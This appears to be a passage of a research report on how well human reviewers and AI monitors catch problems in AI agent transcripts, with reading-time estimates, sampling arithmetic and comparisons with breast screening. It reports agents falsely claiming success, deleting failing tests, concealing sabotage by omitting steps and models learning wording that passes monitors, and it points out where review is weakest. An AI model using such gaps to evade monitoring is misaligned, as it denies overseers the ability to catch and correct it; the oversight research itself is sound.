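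Deliberately misleading advice can also leave people satisfied. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed everyday decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and they shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of people called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Participants were choosing things like fitness trackers and had no reason to suspect the adviser. Auditors start out suspicious, which should help, but the ratings show that a reviewer's satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence that it is honest.

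### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations can also help people catch mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so it is unsurprising that people skipped the checking.

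Five experiments with 731 online workers used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. *Overreliance* was the share of its wrong suggestions that people accepted. On the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance compared with showing only the suggested exit. On small and medium mazes, it made no clear difference. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help at any size, because following them was about as much work as solving the maze.

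In the most obvious version, the highlighted route changed colour where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, as the cost-benefit argument predicts.

These results are good evidence that automation bias is not inevitable, but in the mazes, the AI's route visibly went through a wall whenever it was wrong, so the explanation always exposed the error. In an audit, a false machine explanation may contain no visible contradiction. Most machine explanations are also prose, which is closer to the written directions than to the highlighted route. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task, and suggests building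 more.

For transcripts, a precise reference could serve the same purpose as the highlighted route. If an auditing agent reports that the model deleted a failing test at step 212, a reviewer can check that step. If it reports only that the model "wanted to avoid detection", the reviewer may have to read the whole transcript to judge the claim. References make false accusations easy to reject, but they don't reveal problems that the agent left out.

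Expertise can also make checking take less effort. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while taking the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted finishing less so that they could break the task down and examine the agent's work. The sample is small, but the study suggests that rewarding auditors for the number of items they complete would discourage the most useful behaviour.

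This seems to conflict with the coin-flip trial, where experience did not reliably protect reviewers. The difference may be that experts can recognise an invalid solution but have no mistake to find when choosing between two defensible methods. Expert auditors may therefore be good at catching false claims about code and still defer to an agent on what counts as deceptive.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

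One way to make people think for themselves is to have them decide before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some people saw its advice at once. In three other groups, people either decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it. The table combines these three groups and shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

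| | No AI | Advice at once | Decide first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it reduced the share of wrong suggestions they accepted from 64% to 48%. They still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that they did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct, against 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once). That could be a worthwhile trade-off for an auditor vouching for a whole queue, if missing a problem does far more harm than raising a false alarm.

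It's less clear that deciding first is the best of the three designs, because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. People tended to like and trust the AI less in the conditions where they did better when its suggestions were wrong, so an organisation that chose its review software based on auditors' preferences could easily pick a worse design.

In the coin-flip trial, analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed, which is another reason for caution. If the software records auditors' first decisions before showing them the AI's view, the organisation can see how often they change their minds and, on items whose true status it knows, whether they change towards the right answer. But auditors who decide first have to read the item themselves, so the AI's verdict saves them little or no time.

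An auditor has to see an explanation to judge it, so an organisation can't hide it the way it can hide an auditing agent's verdict. It could, however, show the audited agent's action log first and ask the auditor to write down what the agent did and whether anything needs explaining. An auditor who had already noted that the agent deleted a failing test could then compare that note with the agent's account of its success. Nobody has yet measured whether this order helps auditors catch more false explanations.

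## An estimate of what one reviewer can cover in a day

One person can probably review between three and a few hundred items in a day, depending mainly on how long each one is. No study has measured this for working auditors, so the estimate below is our own, based on figures in the earlier sections.

If a reviewer reads for a time T each day and spends an average time t on each item, the number of items they cover, N, and the number of problems they can expect to find are:

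N = T ÷ t

expected finds = N × prevalence × sensitivity

Five hours is a reasonable value for T. YouTube reportedly set the same limit for its moderators, and it leaves part of the working day for breaks, notes and following up flags. At Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute, a reviewer would read about 71,000 words in five hours, enough to cover the internal explanations for roughly four transcripts if each has 50 full-length explanations.

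| What the reviewer reads | Time per item | Items in five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript with 50 internal explanations | 48–95 minutes | 3–6 |
| Code change of 61 lines | 12–29 minutes | 10–25 |
| Answer of 5,000 tokens | 16 minutes | 19 |
| Short item, at the pace of English mammogram readers | 69 seconds | 260 |

In the first row, the shorter time is for 230-word explanations, and the longer one is for full-length explanations plus a 5,000-token answer. In the second row, the longer time is based on Fagan's inspection rate of 125 lines an hour, and the shorter one on the Cisco study's 300. The last row is for items a trained person can take in almost at a glance, and few machine explanations are that simple.

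The mammogram estimate uses the mean time. Using the median of 36 seconds would give an estimate of 500 mammograms in five hours, about twice as many as a reviewer would complete.

Many real transcripts are longer than any in the table. Failed runs by the AI search agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 65,100 tokens, which would take nearly three and a half hours to read in full. A reviewer could read about three in two days. A transcript of a million tokens would take more than ten days.

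### Reading to find a problem and reading to vouch for an item

Suppose 1% of items contain a problem. One reviewer spends five minutes on each item and catches 70% of the problems, while another spends 75 seconds and catches 30%. Both correctly pass 95% of harmless items. The 70% and 30% figures are only illustrations.

| | Five minutes per item | 75 seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| Items read | 60 | 240 |
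| Problems found | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Problems missed | 0.18 | 1.68 |
| False alarms | 3 | 12 |
| Chance that a passed item hides a problem | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The faster reviewer finds about 70% more problems per day, so an organisation that wants one example of deception should prefer them. But their approval of an item lowers the chance that it contains a problem only from 1% to 0.7%. The slower reviewer would need four days to cover the same 240 items, but would miss 0.72 problems on average instead of 1.68.

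False alarms reduce the faster reviewer's advantage. If each flag takes ten minutes to follow up and that time comes out of the same five hours, the slower reviewer finds 0.38 problems a day and the faster one finds 0.51. Once a follow-up takes longer than about 32 minutes, the slower reviewer finds more.

Without follow-up time, a reviewer who reads twice as fast finds more problems per day only if they still catch more than half as many per item as before. That is hard with text, because a reviewer who reads only half of each transcript may also catch only half as many of its problems. They would then get through twice as many transcripts but find the same number of problems per day. Skimming helps only when problems stand out or the reviewer knows where to look. The extra finds would then tend to be blatant problems, which are a poor guide to what else is in the queue.

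### Which inputs change the answer most

The next table starts from five hours of reading a day, five minutes per item, 1% prevalence, 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity. With those values, a reviewer finds 0.3 problems a day, and a passed item has a 0.5% chance of containing a problem. Each row changes only one input. The longest time per item comes from *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts in which people marked the errors. The prevalence range is close to what Transluce found for severe false claims of success.

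| Input | Range | Problems found per day | Chance that a passed item hides a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 35 minutes to 69 seconds | 0.04 to 1.3 | 0.5% |
| Prevalence | 0.1% to 2% | 0.03 to 0.6 | 0.05% to 1.1% |
| Sensitivity | 30% to 80% | 0.18 to 0.48 | 0.7% to 0.2% |
| Reading hours | 3 to 6 | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.5% |

The number of problems a reviewer finds varies 30-fold with time per item, 20-fold with prevalence, and less than threefold with sensitivity. A reviewer who already catches half of the problems can at most double their finds by reading better. The highest figure in the first row is too optimistic because it depends on a reviewer still catching half of the problems when spending 69 seconds on each item.

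For vouching, the order is different. Sensitivity is the input that an organisation can improve, and reading time helps only as far as it raises sensitivity. Longer hours produce more passes but don't make any of them more trustworthy. Prevalence depends on the AI system rather than the reviewer.

Prevalence is also the input that organisations know least about. An organisation that had measured its reviewers' speed and accuracy exactly could still be wrong about the number of finds by a factor of ten or more.

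### Three experiments on people checking AI work

Several recent experiments give a rough check on these numbers. In the one closest to an audit, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge eight finished runs by a web-browsing agent, half of which gave wrong answers. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per run and could search the web themselves. They reviewed half of the runs in an ordinary display of the agent's steps and screenshots, and the other half in a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

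Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the improvement came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The new display also made participants more confident when they approved a wrong answer, with an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary display.

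Other participants in the same project had often approved wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. One noticed that the agent had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write short Python programs with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed 28 of the 71 errors. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

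In the third experiment, *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short scenario and an AI's written, step-by-step argument about whether the behaviour in the scenario was morally acceptable. Some arguments were sound, but in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

| | Time per item | Items in five hours | Problems caught | False alarms |
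|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 3.8 minutes | 79 | 54% | 4% |
| Park and colleagues | 6.8 minutes (median) | 44 | 39–69% | 16% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 7.8 minutes | 38 | 39% | not reported |

The last two times overstate how long reading takes, because Park and colleagues timed the whole task, including the questions afterwards, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants also had to direct the agent and repair its code. Still, all three times are within a few minutes of the example reviewer's five, and most of the sensitivities are well below that reviewer's 70%. A sensitivity of 40% to 55% looks more realistic and would give 0.24 to 0.33 finds a day at 1% prevalence.

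Even that may be generous, because at least half of the items in each experiment were faulty, and people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. The samples were also small, so 13 catches out of 24 are compatible with a true sensitivity of about 35% to 72%.

Sensitivity also varied widely with the kind of problem. Participants fixed 75% of the hidden errors in one programming task and 8% in another. Readers of the moral arguments flagged 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of missing steps. After accounting for false alarms, d' was about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.7 for missing steps. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common fault in unedited model reasoning. Because of this variation, an auditor's average sensitivity over a test set depends on which problems the designers included.

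Readers were also more critical when they disliked the conclusion. When the AI's verdict matched the accepted answer, they flagged 4% of sound arguments and 31% of those with a missing step. When it didn't, they flagged 27% and 48%. Some of the flags on arguments with a missing step therefore probably reflected disagreement with the verdict rather than detection of the gap. An auditor who is satisfied with an agent's result may likewise look less closely at how the agent reached it.

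In the programming experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This doesn't show that slower reading works better, because repairing an error also takes time. The Cisco code-review rates have the same weakness. Participants also typed for a smaller share of the time when they recognised the error, which is consistent with careful reading but doesn't prove that slower reading helped.

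If a reviewer had the speed and sensitivity from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, and false success claims were as common as in Transluce's two collections, the reviewer would find between 0.04 and 0.8 problems a day. That is between one problem in about five working weeks and about four a week.

### Longer transcripts and harder questions

Labeling agent transcripts for research is much slower. For TRAIL, a first annotator spent 30 to 40 minutes on each transcript, and four further checks took 20 minutes each. *MAADBench* (2026) puts the total at about 115 minutes per transcript, or $38 at $20 an hour. At that rate, one person working five hours a day would need 383 days to get through 1,000 transcripts.

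Even these annotators probably didn't read everything. A person reading at average speed covers about 9,500 tokens in 30 minutes, but TRAIL's transcripts were often too long for a language model to process at once. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) also reports that annotators marked related errors in inconsistent places and sometimes gave reasons that contradicted the passage they had marked.

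MAADBench also reports 27.5 minutes per transcript per annotator for a collection that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. That is 84.3 person-hours divided by 184 transcripts. If the 84.3 hours cover all three annotators, each spent only about nine minutes per transcript, and one reviewer could cover 33 transcripts in a five-hour day instead of 11.

Careful readers may still disagree when they have more time. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students read long, failed agent runs to find the step that caused the failure. When two students read the same run, they picked the same step 40% of the time, and in 38% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The students already knew that something had gone wrong, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

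Two annotators agreed much more closely in *Failure as a Process* (2026), with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94. But both started from the same AI-written draft, whereas the LongRCA students had only factual summaries to help them navigate the runs. The shared draft could explain some of the agreement, although the two projects also used different runs and labels. SearchAuditor's annotators likewise checked passages that an AI had selected, because reading whole runs was too slow. Only one person labelled each run, so there was no second reading to check what this method missed.

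A small test with one reader offers weak evidence that noticing a failure is easier than explaining it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a person with a software background read 40 agent runs without knowing which had failed. The reader avoided flagging successful runs, but usually blamed a step at which the agent's chance of success had already dropped or did not change.

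Extra reading time may not help reviewers answer some questions. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 graduates an AI's written reasoning on school maths problems and asked which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would change a later one. The graduates were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They took 52 seconds per question on average, or about 340 questions a day, and those who took longer did no better. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

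This test was unusually hard. In one example the correct answer was the filler sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the sentence with the number that the later step used. The number was also in the original question, so the model could probably still find it after that sentence was deleted. A reader could fail such a question and still notice that an agent was planning to deceive someone. But an auditor who reports that an agent acted *because of* something in its written reasoning is making the kind of claim these readers got wrong. An auditor who made such claims about more items would mostly produce more wrong explanations.

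In *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 18 graduate students judged whether updates to an agent's stored skills had broken anything. Given the change and three raw transcripts, they took a median of 83 seconds per judgment, not much longer than a mammogram reader takes. It's unclear how accurate they were at that speed, because the published rates for harmful updates caught and missed add up to 80% in this condition, when they should add up to 100%.

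### How far the comparison with mammograms holds

Cancer is about as prevalent among women screened for breast cancer in England as problems are in the example. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that screening found cancer in 8,761 of 1,069,566 women, and that another 2,046 developed symptoms of it within three years. That is a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 81%. A reader with that sensitivity who read 260 mammograms in a five-hour day would find about two cancers, whereas someone as fast and accurate as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants would find 0.4 problems in a day. The 81% is for two readers per case, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.

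Most of that gap comes from speed, and training is unlikely to close it because people have to read text in sequence. Having to connect distant passages slows them further. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a faulty piece of AI reasoning. Several complained about its length, and four said they could not trace its conclusions back to their premises.

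Calculating the 81% required the three-year follow-up. AI audits have no equivalent, but researchers can sometimes check an explanation method indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test scenarios to make them more realistic, which should make a model less likely to suspect a test. Their explanations of the model's activations did mention such suspicions less often. This supports the method on average, but an auditor can't use it to check whether a particular flag was right, as they could with a biopsy.

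Nobody has tested people with training comparable to a radiologist's, so the experiments may underestimate what a professional auditor could do. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no difference, which suggests that auditors need knowledge of the subject more than practice at reading AI output. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs did. The feedback may have helped, or they may have got used to the tasks.

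Unlike an X-ray, an explanation can also be worded to persuade its reviewer. Park and colleagues reworded some of their arguments with phrases such as "without doubt", which cut readers' odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. They chose these phrases because earlier studies had linked them to trust. A model trained on human approval could learn for itself which wording works best, as Wen and colleagues' models did when they learned to make wrong answers more convincing.

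None of these experiments measured sensitivity on text whose author was trying to hide something. The web agent and the coding agent presented faulty work as finished, and the moral arguments contained errors that researchers had inserted. An agent trying to conceal sabotage could leave out the incriminating step, and Park and colleagues' readers caught missing steps less often than any other fault.

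## Choosing which explanations people read

When people can read only a small part of what AI systems write, how an organisation picks that part limits what the audit can show. It can pick items at random, pick more of them where a problem would do the most harm, or let an AI monitor pick the suspicious ones, which is called *triage*. A random sample gives the best estimate of how common a problem is but turns up few examples of a rare one. Triage finds far more examples per hour of reading, though on its own it can't be used to estimate how many problems remain in the unread items.

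### How many random items are enough

A randomly chosen item leads to a find if it contains a problem and the reviewer catches it, which has a probability of prevalence × sensitivity. The chance of at least one find in n random items is therefore:

1 − (1 − prevalence × sensitivity)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be roughly 3 ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity). The table gives rounded values.

| Prevalence | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who catches 60% | Reviewer who catches 30% |
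|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

At five minutes per item, one person would need 83 five-hour days to read 5,000 items. If each item were a 5,000-token answer, reading them all would take more than 260 days.

Statisticians often use the same arithmetic in reverse. According to the *rule of three*, if a reviewer finds no problems in n random items, one can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below 3 ÷ n. This assumes the reviewer never misses a problem. For a reviewer who misses some, the limit is 3 ÷ (n × sensitivity), where sensitivity is the share of problems the reviewer catches. If a reviewer finds nothing in 1,000 items, the limit is 0.3% for a reviewer who catches every problem and 0.5% for one who catches 60% of them.

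The correction can be much larger, because sensitivity depends on the kind of problem. In the programming experiment described earlier, participants fixed only 8% of the hidden errors in one task. At that sensitivity, reviewing 1,000 items and finding no problems would rule out only a prevalence above about 4%. Finding no problems in a sample is good evidence about the kinds a reviewer would usually recognise, but very weak evidence about other kinds.

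The formula also assumes that someone has checked every flag. A reviewer who wrongly flags 5% of harmless items would raise about 250 false alarms in 5,000 items. Ruling them out at ten minutes each would take about 42 hours. If a flag concerns what the model believed, ruling it out may be impossible.

The explanations must also be sampled independently. An auditor who reads 50 explanations from each of 100 transcripts has read 5,000 explanations, but if problems affect whole transcripts, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 5,000. A sample can also represent only the records it came from. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that major findings in the Hugging Face investigation emerged only after OpenAI had supplied more complete data, so reading the earlier records more carefully might not have helped.

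### Reading more where a problem would do more harm

Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, and 10,000 of them come from agents that can change its live systems. Of these high-risk transcripts, 1% contain a problem, compared with 0.02% of the other 90,000. A reviewer who catches 60% of the problems in the transcripts they read would expect to find 0.7 problems in 1,000 transcripts chosen at random. The same reviewer would expect to find 5.4 by reading 900 high-risk transcripts and 100 others.

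The company can still estimate the total number of problems if every transcript had a known chance of selection. Each high-risk transcript in the sample stands for about 11 in the full set, and each low-risk one stands for 900, so the estimate for the low-risk group is very unstable. Finding one problem there would add 1,500 to the estimate (900 ÷ 0.6), and finding none would still allow for up to 4,500, while the true number in this example is 18.

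Risk-weighted sampling is therefore a good way to check the most dangerous work for problems, but it provides little assurance about everything else. It also depends on someone guessing correctly where the danger is. If an agent with a dull job has access that nobody knew about, people will hardly read its transcripts.

Anthropic already does something similar with its automatic monitors. According to the blog rud.is (2026), which went through the company's August risk report, the monitors check all of some kinds of internal agent work and well under 1% of others. Further filtering leaves about 50 sessions a week for researchers to review by hand. If each session were as long as the failed search runs mentioned in the last section, reading all 50 in full would keep about seven people busy.

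### What a filter never shows

Some collections are so large that triage is the only practical option. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search in which two stages of AI screening flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about one in 52. At five minutes each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 380 years to read the flagged transcripts. The search led to four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. One of these incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

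To learn how many problems a filter missed, people have to read a random sample of the *unflagged* items too.

In the earlier example of 10,000 explanations, the filter flagged 670 items, which contained 180 of the 200 problems, and passed 9,330, which contained the other 20. An auditor with 60% sensitivity reads every flagged item and finds 108 problems, which suggests that the flagged items contain about 180. The auditor then reads 500 random unflagged items and finds no problems. By the corrected rule of three, at most 3 ÷ (500 × 0.6), or 1%, of the unflagged items contain a problem. That is at most about 93 items, so the filter caught at least 66% of the problems (180 of 273).

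The filter did catch 90% of the problems, but showing this would take much more reading. Reading about 2,300 unflagged items and finding no problems would be enough, but this would rarely happen with a filter that missed 20 problems, because a sample that size would contain about three of them on average. If the auditor had found one problem among the 500 items, the best estimate would have been 31 misses, with an upper limit of nearly 150.

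The auditor's sensitivity doesn't affect the 66% as long as it is the same for flagged and unflagged items, but it probably isn't. Problems are rarer among unflagged items, so reviewers are more likely to miss them, and the problems that remain may also be the hardest to find. If the auditor caught only 30% of the problems among unflagged items, there could be as many as 187 there, and the filter might have caught less than half of all problems.

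Neither a person nor a filter can find reasoning in a transcript if the model never wrote it down. This is one reason Lindsey considers it more urgent to build monitors that inspect activations directly.

The check is much weaker when problems are rare. If the 10,000 explanations contained 20 problems instead of 200, the filter would flag 18 and miss 2. Even if the auditor sampled 500 unflagged items and found no problems, there could still be about 95 misses, so the auditor could say only that the filter had caught at least 16% of the problems. To raise that figure to 50%, the auditor would need to review about 2,600 unflagged items without finding a problem, roughly five times as many items as the filter flagged.

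Because this is expensive, developers often measure a filter against another AI system instead. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude rate the safety of each conversation just after it replies and give the conversation a priority score for human review. Claude Fable 5's ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

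This shows that a filter can replace one that takes more compute, but not how many harmful conversations both miss. If the stronger classifier caught 80% of harmful conversations, the self-assessments could be catching between 62% and 82%. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June, self-assessment has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is a good reason to use it, and also to doubt that any one classifier identifies every harmful conversation. The results concern people misusing Claude, so they don't show how well a model would report its own deception.

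A filter can also fail completely without anyone noticing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for about 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The logging was off too, so none of those exchanges reached review. An empty review queue looks the same whether the filter found nothing or never ran. An organisation can tell the difference by drawing its random sample from a separate record of all sessions and checking that the filter produced a result for each one.

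### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that software can safely set how much human attention an item gets comes from breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists also used the software to help detect cancers in the images.

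The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. The table combines the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the detection rates from the expert panel position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

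| | AI support | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, found more cancers and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but this could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that interval cancers were at most 20% more common with AI support than with standard reading. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, just within that limit.

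An interim check, meant to make sure that detection had not dropped, had covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim detection rates as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. An organisation that is cutting back on human reading could build in a similar check.

Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but misses did not fall by as much, with only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers may have been ones that the next round would have found anyway, or that would never have caused harm. The expert panel leans towards a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. It took follow-up to learn how little the number of misses had changed. An audit team that doubled its flags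 after installing a new monitor would also need follow-up to learn whether it was missing fewer problems.

Most importantly for auditors, a radiologist read every examination in MASAI. The software determined only whether a second radiologist would read it too, so it could not have saved more than half of the reading. An organisation that can read only 1% of its transcripts needs a filter that excludes items, and MASAI did not test such a filter. The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing how many people read each image from the effect of the software's help in reading it.

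*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, suggests what would happen if radiologists read only the examinations with the top score. The version used in MASAI gave that score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. The new version had improved only on cancers that people were already catching. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, in which case no software could have flagged them all. But a company that improved its monitor by testing it on problems its auditors had found could easily see its scores rise every year while the monitor kept missing the same problems.

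### What AI audits lack

MASAI could measure sensitivity because undetected cancers usually become apparent later. The researchers also had a standard method to compare against, and random assignment made the two groups similar.

AI companies could copy the random assignment by sending some transcripts to two readers and others to one reader with a monitor, then comparing the numbers of confirmed finds. Follow-up is much harder. Some AI misbehaviour comes to light later, as the January incident did, but if only the clumsiest deceptions surface, a low number of later incidents is weak evidence that careful ones are rare.

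Time is another obstacle. The final MASAI results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first women joined the trial. AI companies replace their models several times a year, and a monitor's accuracy on one model may not carry over to the next, especially if the next one writes down less of its reasoning. A model could also learn during training which wording a monitor lets through, while tumours don't adapt to the software that looks for them. A company would have to repeat the check of unflagged items for each new model, and would still have much less certainty than the Swedish researchers had.

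### What companies disclose about their own review

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a set of figures for companies to publish about AI development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems carry out, how well people can oversee and intervene in agents' actions on the company's systems, and how the company allocates its computing power. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures.

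To judge human review, an outsider would need to know what share of real problems reach a person and what share of those the person recognises. Companies do not publish these figures. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on made-up transcripts of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports how often the monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many get through the later filters to human review. The share that monitors flag could be much higher than the share that people catch. For example, if a monitor flagged 90% of the transcripts and the later filters kept 70% of those, people would see 63%. A reviewer who recognised 60% of the harmful transcripts they saw would then catch 38% of the total.

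In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues in part that monitoring would help limit the harm from a misaligned model, and an appendix describes how the company monitors internal use. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. They read a version containing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these examples gave them a lower opinion of the company's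 monitoring than the public evidence had.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal report, so it gives an expert opinion of Anthropic's argument but doesn't measure what the monitoring misses. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording but none of their conclusions. A critical review published on those terms is probably more credible than a favourable one would have been.

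Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company and give them access similar to what its own risk assessors have. If the evaluators can draw their own sample of unflagged sessions, they could estimate how many problems the monitors miss without relying on the company's account. Based on the figures above, they would need to read a few thousand sessions to learn much about rare problems.

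### Reading summaries instead

People can also read less of each item. A 200-word summary of a 5,000-token answer takes about 50 seconds to read, so in five hours a reviewer could read about 357 summaries instead of 19 full answers.

Anthropic has several tools that work this way. *Hierarchical summarization*, described on Anthropic's alignment blog, summarises individual interactions, then summarises those summaries, and flags overtly harmful use for people to examine. The monitor has a list of harms to look for but is also instructed to flag harms not on the list. Anthropic's Insights tool has Claude answer the same set of questions about each conversation in a sample, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user, and then groups or counts the answers. This suits questions that someone has already thought to ask, but is less likely to turn up misconduct that nobody expected.

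A third tool, Clio, groups similar conversations so researchers can see what people use Claude for without reading millions of chats. In a test on artificial data, *Clio* (2024) recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. That accuracy is good enough for describing common uses, but it is little evidence that Clio would catch rare problems. If 0.1% of conversations contained sabotage and the summaries left them all out, the overall mix would barely change.

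Even poor summaries are useful to a reviewer who wants a single example of a problem. Reading 19 times as many items makes finding one more likely, as long as the summaries keep the evidence for more than about one problem in 19 and the reviewer recognises it as well as in the originals. A reviewer who must vouch for each item will miss a problem if the summary omits the evidence or if the reviewer fails to recognise it. If the summaries keep the evidence for 70% of problems and the reviewer recognises 60% of those, the review catches 42%.

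Summaries are also unlikely to lose evidence at random. A model writing a summary keeps what seems important, so it may leave out a single odd command in a long, successful session. It may also accept the agent's own account of that command. MINT Research notes that METR's analysis agents repeatedly omitted evidence. Readers get no warning, because an incomplete summary reads as smoothly as a complete one.

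As with a filter, the remedy is to read the full text behind a random sample of summaries that looked clean. If an auditor with 60% sensitivity read 300 of these full answers and found nothing, at most 1.7% of the clean-looking summaries would omit a problem present in the full text. At 16 minutes an answer, the check would take about 16 working days.

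## Second readers, planted test items and working conditions

A second reader catches some of the problems that the first one misses, but fewer than if their misses were independent, because people tend to miss the same things. An organisation can measure how many problems two readers catch together by hiding known problems in the ordinary queue and counting how many they flag. Breast screening programmes use second readers and airports use hidden test items, and both have published enough results to show how well these methods work.

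### What a second reader adds

In *double reading*, two people judge the same item. The second reader may or may not see the first reader's opinion beforehand. If the two disagree about a mammogram, a screening programme can recall the woman anyway, ask the readers to reach a consensus or, as in England, send the case to a third reader or a panel.

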